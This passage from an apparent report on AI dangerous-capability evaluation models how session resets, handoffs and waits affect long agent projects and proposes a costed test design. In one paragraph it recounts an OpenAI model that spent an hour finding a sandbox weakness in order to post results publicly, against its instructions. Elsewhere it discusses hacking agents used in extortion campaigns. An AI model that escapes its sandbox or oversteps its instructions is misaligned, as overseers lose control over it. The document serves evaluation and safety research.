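The 38 percent average in the last row combines easy projects, of which the agent would complete about 76 percent, with hard ones, of which it would complete only 0.4 percent. With ten independent attempts at a hard project, its chance of succeeding at least once would still be only about 4 percent. An evaluator who applied the 38 percent average to every project would expect at least one of the ten attempts to succeed almost every time.

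### Adding the breaks between sessions

A simple model can include the risk of losing project state. Let s be the chance that a session does its part of the work when it has everything it needs to know. Let q be the chance that all the necessary state survives from one session to the next. A project of n sessions has n − 1 boundaries, so its chance of success is

s^n × q^(n−1)

This model is illustrative, and the inputs here are invented. Suppose a project has 20 sessions. Given the correct state, each session has a 95 percent chance of doing its part (s = 0.95), and the state has a 98 percent chance of surviving each boundary between sessions (q = 0.98). All 20 sessions would do their part 36 percent of the time, and the state would survive all 19 boundaries 68 percent of the time. The project would therefore succeed about 24 percent of the time, although a component test that gave the agent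 the correct state would show a 95 percent success rate.

If the agent notices and repairs half the losses before they do harm, q is effectively 0.99 and the project's chance of success rises to about 30 percent. Perfect memory would raise it to 36 percent. With q at 0.90, it would be 5 percent.

A q of 0.98 is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because if a session needs 20 separate facts, each must have a 99.9 percent chance of surviving. Some of the controlled memory tests found much larger losses, but their tasks were built around facts the agent had to remember, and many sessions in an ordinary project depend less on memory.

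The per-session success rate, s, is also uncertain. Even with perfect memory, each session has to succeed 96.6 percent of the time for a 20-session project to have an even chance of success. METR's data are much weaker at such high success rates than at 50 percent. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole suite contained. Ord notes that two formulas fit the existing data about equally well but give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

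Even the 80 percent horizon is in dispute. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that his model, which also allowed for these differences, gave recent AI models 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. This is plausible because 29 percent of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, as Nguyen and Fithian note. For now, an evaluator who needs s for a long project should measure it on sessions like the project's instead of deriving it from a published horizon.

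### Errors that get repaired, repeated or overtaken by events

In this model, one failed session ruins the project, but real projects can often recover. In the Bun migration, for example, a later session could read the compiler's list of errors and fix what an earlier one had broken. If later sessions repaired four out of five failed sessions and half the memory losses, the project's chance of success would rise from 24 to about 68 percent. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because repairs take time and may add sessions.

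The model also assumes that failures are independent, but a wrong note can mislead every session that reads it. Suppose 5 percent of projects have a bad note near the start that ruins every later session, and the other 95 percent have no failures. About 95 percent of sessions succeed, and so do 95 percent of projects. If the same number of failures were spread at random across sessions, only 36 percent of projects would succeed. Multiplying the success rates of sessions can therefore make a project look much harder than it is.

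The remaining 5 percent are hard to rescue, however. Starting again from the same notes repeats the mistake, and asking three new sessions to check the work doesn't help if all three rely on the same incorrect note. The website agent's claim that the export tool was fixed could mislead any number of later sessions. A component test would miss the problem because the examiner supplies correct notes.

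Waiting creates a different problem, because a perfectly preserved note can become false in the meantime. Suppose the 20-session project includes four long waits, and during each one there is a 10 percent chance that something important changes and the agent misses it. The project's chance of success falls from 24 to 16 percent. Neither better summaries nor a faster agent would help. The 10 percent is invented, and there is little basis for a measured figure because none of the memory tests described earlier included a real wait.

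### Whether the agent can try again

A failed attempt matters much less if the agent can undo it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of environment in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. In a *non-stateful* environment, the attacker can restore the starting conditions or practise on identical copies. A *stateful* environment keeps the effects of earlier attempts. "State" here means the condition of the target, not the agent's notes. For example, an attacker who has copied a file of scrambled passwords can keep guessing on their own computer, but guessing on a live login page may lock the account after a few tries.

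Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve an agent without outside help. The agent ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small open model. On 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students, it succeeded on 58 percent of single attempts. When the attacker could reset the puzzles, eight hours of computing on one high-end AI chip improved performance by more than 40 percent relative to that baseline and cost less than $36.

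The best method was to have the model read its latest failed attempt, rewrite its own instructions and start again, which worked better than simply repeating the task. The harness cleared the agent's memory between attempts, so this was a context reset with a note about what had gone wrong. Letting a single attempt run longer also helped, but the agent often got stuck repeating the same command, so the extra turns weren't really new chances. A reset can therefore help an agent if it comes with a good note and the environment can also be reset.

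In a stateful environment, the attacker has only one attempt at the target, so they must improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks. This is possible but usually takes more resources. After Wei and colleagues further trained the model on 33 of its own successful practice runs, it also did better on new puzzles. The model is old and weak by current standards, so its scores are weak evidence about today's agents, but the difference between having one attempt and having many still applies.

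In the 20-session example, allowing one independent retry per session would raise s from 0.95 to 0.9975 and the project's chance of success from 24 percent to about 65 percent. But the agent would have to recognise each failure, and failures are usually easier to recognise in an intrusion than in a laboratory.

Attackers can sometimes get extra attempts by changing targets, though not if they need to get into one particular company. If an agent has a 24 percent chance of breaking into any one company and attacks 30 of them, it should succeed about seven times, even if it can try each company only once. Defenders can reduce this number by sharing what they learn from the first attacks.

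### When component tests mislead

Component tests are most likely to overstate what an unsupervised agent can finish when they supply information that the agent would otherwise have to preserve over many sessions. They overstate it more if mistakes stay hidden until later steps depend on them, if a failed attempt can't be undone, or if the project includes long waits. A months-long intrusion into one well-defended company could have all of these features. So could a weapons project run by an agent alone, where each physical test might also take days and use up scarce material.

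Single-session tests are most likely to understate the danger when an evaluator counts only first attempts but an attacker could make hundreds. An agent that finds a software flaw in 5 percent of its attempts looks weak in a single test, but it would find the flaw more than 99 percent of the time if it had 100 independent attempts on a copy of the software. Tests with short time limits can also miss what an agent could achieve with automatic checks and time to fix its errors. If an agent scores low when it has to manage its own memory, that score could badly understate what it could do for a criminal who keeps notes for it.

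An evaluator can make both kinds of error on the same project. For example, an intruder might have unlimited attempts to crack stolen passwords offline, but only one chance to use them without setting off an alarm. The evaluator could underestimate the agent's chance of success at the first step and overestimate it at the second. These errors won't necessarily cancel out, because the agent has to complete both steps.

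Repeated failure at one step can be more informative than any of these calculations. If the project can't succeed without that step, and the agent still fails after many attempts with good tools and correct notes, better memory alone won't enable it to finish the project. But it might still finish with help from a person or another model, or by a different route to the same goal.

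## Should assessments include resets, handoffs and waiting, and how could they?

Most cases are less clear than one in which an agent repeatedly fails at an essential step. An agent that can do every step may still lose track of the project during a month of interruptions, and apparently no dangerous-capability test has measured how much each interruption sets it back. Whether evaluators should measure this depends on how they would use the result and how much the testing would cost.

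### The case for testing breaks

Attackers already save project state between sessions, as the group with the campaign memory did. An evaluator who tests an agent without stored state is therefore testing a weaker system than attackers use.

Some abilities and failures also appear only after an agent has worked for a while. OpenAI gives an example from the long-running model it tried out internally. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was meant to prevent this, then made the submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. An evaluator who stopped the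 test after half an hour would have concluded that the sandbox worked.

OpenAI argues that evaluations are most useful when they match the mix and length of runs in real use. It found that improving the model's results on tests built from earlier failures made it behave more safely in use. It says developers also need close monitoring, because no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

This is an argument for longer tests, and OpenAI doesn't extend it to resets, handoffs or waiting. But if real runs go through several compactions and a weekend without a reply, a test that reflects real use should probably include such breaks too. A developer could count them in its own logs before deciding which to include.

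### What developers have agreed to do

Safety frameworks mostly cover this under *elicitation*, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives careful prompts and access to outside tools as examples. The frameworks use *scaffolding* for what this reference calls the harness.

The most detailed commitments are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Companies can choose whether to sign it. Those that do commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, which must at least match two things:

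- what the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario could get out of the model
- how the developer expects people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolding and tools.

Signatories also commit to giving their evaluators enough computing power for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs" and for repeat runs. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. It lists long-horizon planning among the abilities that could create risk.

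This wording probably already covers compaction and saved notes, because both attackers and ordinary products use them. A signatory that tests a model without memory hasn't matched an attacker who gives it memory. The Code's evaluation rules don't mention handoffs or waiting, so it's less clear whether the rules apply to either.

A signatory could also meet these commitments without learning how much a break lowers performance. It could switch compaction on and report the score with no comparison. But the Code's examples of good method include changing one part of an evaluation at a time, running enough trials for adequate statistical power, and documenting how the test differs from the real world. Comparing runs with and without resets would fit these examples. At the least, a developer whose test included no waiting could say so.

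Elsewhere, the Code defines a type of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This definition is for judging a developer's own security, not for testing its models. Still, it would be strange for a developer to prepare its defences for a months-long attack and then test its model only on tasks that take an afternoon.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, has compared developers' reported practice with the Code's rules on elicitation. Its *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and weapons-related results based on five attempts at each question. These practices let the model use more tokens or make more attempts, but they don't interrupt its work.

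The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has no specific rule on elicitation or scaffolding, but some of its thresholds name realistic actors. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. Another concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Anthropic commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case that its models are dangerous, and to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

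A 2024 version of the policy required tests to match the efforts Anthropic expected from potential adversaries, but the current version doesn't. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic also has commitments under a separate framework for complying with California law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under the EU Code and California law. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because a better harness might get more out of the same model. It has also treated models as having passed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

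OpenAI's risk tiers for hacking describe long projects. The second of the three tiers gives the example of a model that can conduct long-running, stealthy campaigns, and the third includes sustained operations from start to finish without human intervention. But the framework doesn't specify how long a test of these abilities should last or whether it should include breaks.

None of these documents calls for a test that deliberately adds resets, handoffs or waiting. There are also four good reasons a developer might not want to run one.

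### A person can keep the notes

CSIS describes an actor's route to a harmful outcome as a ladder. The actor has already built part of it from money, expertise, equipment and contacts, and AI adds some of the missing rungs. But a criminal who keeps his own notes doesn't need the AI to remember the project.

For that threat model, the objection is right, and an evaluator should test the model together with a person, as in the biology trial. METR made a similar distinction in an example protocol from 2024, which covers AI systems that can complete harmful tasks without humans being the bottleneck, whether or not a human started the tasks. METR recommended separate evaluations for the danger of a model giving people technical advice.

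A person's time is limited, though. Suppose an extortionist has 30 intrusions under way, each needing one session a day. If he spends 20 minutes briefing the agent for each session, that takes ten hours a day. If the agent keeps its own records and he only spends two minutes checking them, it takes one hour. Persistence could therefore let him attack more companies at once, even if it doesn't change whether he can break into any one of them. CSIS counts a substantial increase in speed or scale as a significant danger in its own right.

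Tests of persistence are therefore useful for assessing the risk of large criminal campaigns, even when a person is involved. They are most useful for assessing an agent that works against its developer's wishes, because no person keeps notes for it. CSIS recommends that evaluations measure which human interventions are still necessary. In a test with breaks, an evaluator could report this as minutes of human help per session.

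### Long tests are slow and expensive

METR designed its 2024 protocol so that a small team could complete it in about a month for a few million dollars. It recommended budgeting at least twice as much for computing on each run as a person's labour on the task would cost. For a 40-hour project at an assumed $100 an hour, that is at least $8,000 per run. Measuring the effect of a reset takes many runs, and a real wait could use up most of the month.

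For hacking and software projects, an evaluator can avoid much of this cost. A simulated clock can skip five days in a second, and a test can start shortly before the break instead of at the beginning of the project. METR also hoped to find cheaper tests with a known relationship to the full tests, so that evaluators could reserve the full tests for the most important decisions.

The objection is much stronger for weapons projects that need laboratory work. A simulated clock can test whether an agent remembers to check its cell cultures on the right day, but not whether the cells are still alive. For these projects, it is probably more sensible to run component tests and assume that a determined group will find a way to keep track of the project.

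### Better harnesses may close the gap

Anthropic's context resets became unnecessary within one model generation, and its hosted service can already resume a run from a full log. If an improved harness prevents most losses within a year, an evaluator could spend millions of dollars measuring a temporary weakness.

This is a good reason not to rely on the weakness, but also a reason to measure it. Suppose a developer judges a model safe to release partly because it tends to lose its place in long projects. Six months later, someone publishes a better memory tool, and the model can now finish them. Testing the model with ideal notes before release would have given the developer a rough idea of how much a better memory tool could help. METR's criterion for adequate elicitation was whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's results. A developer that knows its model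 does much better with good notes has to assume that another team could do this.

A better harness can't by itself stop stored facts from going out of date, so the objection is strongest for projects in which little changes from outside, such as writing malicious software. It is weaker for a long intrusion, in which the victim may change its passwords or replace a server while the agent waits.

### The developer may already have applied its safeguards

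If a developer already considers a model dangerous enough to need its strongest safeguards, another test may not change how it handles the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI wouldn't remove those safeguards because of evidence that resets make the models slightly less capable at hacking, since it applies them whenever it can't rule out High capability.

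But OpenAI judged that none of the three models had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so better evidence could still change that decision. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is even more closely related to persistence. A model would reach it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Their work presumably includes projects that last for months and pass from one person to another several times.

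The same field may also have a higher threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore required another capability assessment when a model moved to stronger safeguards, to confirm that it didn't need even stronger ones. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, the level above High. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

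The objection is mostly right for Astra's hacking ability, because OpenAI has no higher threshold left to check. A persistence test could still help OpenAI choose safeguards, for example by measuring how quickly a fresh agent can resume a campaign after OpenAI bans an account.

### A test with five conditions

A test of persistence can use a harmless task if it has the same structure as a harmful one. Later steps must depend on earlier discoveries, some failed attempts must leave no trace, and the agent must have limits to respect and an outside event to wait for. The website move has all of these features, so an evaluator could build a working copy of the fictional shop.

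Doing well on a harmless stand-in task, such as moving a website, shows that an agent can carry a project across sessions. It doesn't show that the agent can hack, so the evaluator would have to combine the result with component tests of the harmful skills. The evaluator would also need more than one stand-in, because models are trained on a lot of text about moving websites and may need fewer notes for that than for an unfamiliar job. Other stand-ins could include tracing a fault through a simulated factory, or growing ordinary yeast in a simulated laboratory where mistakes show up several days later.

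The evaluator would run each task under five conditions:

| Condition | What happens | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous run | The agent keeps its context throughout | Baseline for the others |
| Forced resets | The harness clears the context several times, and the agent resumes from its own notes and files | Continuous run |
| Handoff | A fresh agent running a different model takes over with the first agent's notes and files | Continuous runs by each model |
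| Simulated wait | The agent keeps its context, but the clock jumps five days and some facts change | The same jump with nothing changed |
| Ideal notes | The same resets, but with notes written by the tester | Forced resets |

The task, budget and tools should be the same in every condition. The continuous run should fit inside the model's context window, because otherwise the harness will compact it and the baseline will already include some loss of information. If the task is too long for this, the evaluator should at least report the number of compactions.

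The agent should know that a session can end at any time, but not when. If it gets a warning, it can write one careful note just before each reset, which is easier than keeping its notes up to date throughout. Real sessions end both with and without warning, so an evaluator could test both conditions.

The ideal notes are like the oracle conditions in the memory tests, and they are easy to get wrong. They should contain everything important that the agent had learned by that point, and nothing else. If the agent hasn't yet discovered why images go missing, the tester mustn't put the reason in the notes, because they would then add to the agent's knowledge as well as preserve it.

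Handoffs have a different complication, because the second model may be better or worse at the task than the first. If a strong model takes over from a weak one, the project could go better than it would have without the handoff. The evaluator can allow for this by running each model alone and having each take over from the other.

During the simulated wait, the shop adds thirty products and changes a password. The agent keeps its full context, so if it then tells the owner that every product is on the new site, it has failed to recheck an old fact rather than forgotten it. The comparison run, in which nothing changes, shows whether an agent that does well is checking sensibly or wasting hours checking everything.

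### What to measure

Software can check the finished site for *completion*. All 630 products should be on it with their images, the new server should send order confirmations, and the old site should have stayed online until the owner approved the new one. Partial scores are useful too, but only alongside the completion rate.

*Repeated work* is the share of the agent's actions that redo something already finished or retry something that failed. The evaluator has to define in advance which repetition counts, because some is sensible. For example, an agent might look at five of the finished pages to check its notes before it continues, but copying all 420 again would waste its budget.

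To measure *action on outdated facts*, the evaluator changes several facts during the wait and counts how many the agent relies on without checking. Some changes should be easy to notice, such as an expired password, which causes an error straight away, and others should be harder, such as a missing product, which causes no error.

To measure whether the agent has retained its limits, a test must give it a chance to break them. After each interruption, the test could offer a quick way to copy the shop's whole database, including customer records. The evaluator should record whether the agent obeys the rule and whether the rule is still in its notes. An agent that never takes the shortcut may have remembered the rule, or may not have needed the shortcut.

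The last measure is the *resources used to resume*, in tokens, time and minutes of human help between the restart and the first useful new step. If resets left the completion rate unchanged but tripled the resources needed, that would matter a lot to a small-time criminal but hardly at all to a state.

### How many runs would it take?

Suppose an agent completes 60 percent of continuous runs and 45 percent of runs with resets, with 40 runs in each condition. (The figures are invented.) That looks like a substantial loss. But the standard error of a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, with n runs in each condition, is

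√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

The standard error here is 11 percentage points. The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from −7 to +37 points. So the data are consistent with resets causing a very large loss, no loss, or a small improvement.

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if a difference of a given size really exists. With 40 runs in each condition, the power to detect a true loss of 15 points is only about 27 percent. For the usual target of 80 percent, the number of runs in each condition is roughly

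n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

That comes to about 170. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference, as these invented results show:

| Comparison | Rates | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, continuous run against resets | 60% and 45% | About 170 |
| Completion, ideal notes against the agent's own notes | 57% and 45% | About 270 |
| Completion, continuous run against ideal notes | 60% and 57% | About 4,200 |
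| Runs in which the agent breaks a limit, with resets against without | 30% and 5% | About 32 |

If these were the true rates, the agent's notes would account for 12 of the 15 points lost. The other three would come from the reset itself, for example from rereading files. Confirming those three points would take 4,200 long runs in each condition, which no evaluator is going to pay for. But 40 runs would be enough to detect a large increase in broken limits, like the one Chen found after compaction. An evaluator with a small budget could therefore learn more by testing whether agents keep to limits than by testing whether they complete the task.

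At $8,000 each, the 340 runs for the first comparison would cost about $2.7 million, which could be METR's whole budget for the protocol. Doing 170 runs in each of the five conditions would cost $6.8 million. The costs could be lower, since an agent may finish a run without spending the full $8,000.

The runs should also cover many different tasks, since 170 runs of one task reveal little about performance on another. METR found large differences in success even between repeated runs with the same agent and prompt.

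Under METR's protocol, if a developer's safety argument depends on the model being below some threshold and the 95 percent interval includes that threshold, the developer must either collect more data or treat the model as above it. This rule would be useful for tests with resets too. A developer with only 40 runs in each condition couldn't argue that resets make its model safe, and would have to assume that an attacker's agent could do as well as in the continuous runs.

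### Starting from saved midpoints

Most of that money would pay for agents to repeat the first half of the project. An evaluator could instead have an agent do the first half once, save everything, and run the second half several times from that point. The agent would keep its context in one run and have only its notes and files in another. Both runs would start with the same half-finished website, so a difference in their results couldn't come from how the first half went.

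Suppose that, from such midpoints, both continuations succeed 40 percent of the time, only the continuous one succeeds 20 percent of the time, only the one with a reset succeeds 5 percent of the time, and both fail 35 percent of the time. The completion rates are again 60 and 45 percent, but because the outcomes are paired, about 80 midpoints would be enough for 80 percent power. The 80 first halves and 160 second halves would take as much work as 120 full runs, instead of 340. Testing all five conditions would take as much work as 240 full runs, instead of 850.

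The real saving would probably be smaller. One reset in the middle should do less damage than several, and a smaller difference takes more pairs to detect. The example also assumes that the two outcomes from each midpoint usually match. If they were unrelated, the evaluator would need about 170 midpoints, though each would still save half a run.

To save a midpoint, the evaluator has to save the files, the servers, the simulated clock, the agent's permissions and its full context. When OpenAI replayed situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it warned that the model might not repeat the behaviour, because of randomness and because the reconstruction was imperfect. An evaluator should therefore continue from each midpoint more than once if possible. Some midpoints should come from runs that were going badly, since agents often have to resume work that has gone wrong.

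The evaluator can make the test even cheaper by writing the midpoint by hand. Every model could start with the half-finished website and a note claiming that the export tool now works. The evaluator would then see which models check the claim before using the tool on hundreds of pages. Since none of the models wrote the note, this tests how well they take over a project, not how well they keep records.

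Evaluators could also add breaks to tests they already run. AISI could clear an agent's context halfway through some of its simulated network attacks and compare the results with attempts that used ordinary compaction. METR already restarts some runs when its infrastructure fails. It could resume a random half of those runs from whatever files survived and restart the rest as usual, which would provide some evidence about interruptions for very little money.

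None of these shortcuts shows how losses build up over twenty resets. An evaluator could check how far to trust the shortcuts by running both the midpoint test and the full test on two or three models. If the midpoint results predicted the full results well, the midpoint test might be enough for the next model, at least until the harness changed. The evaluator would have to keep running the full test if the predictions were poor, for instance because a wrong note did most of its damage several sessions later.
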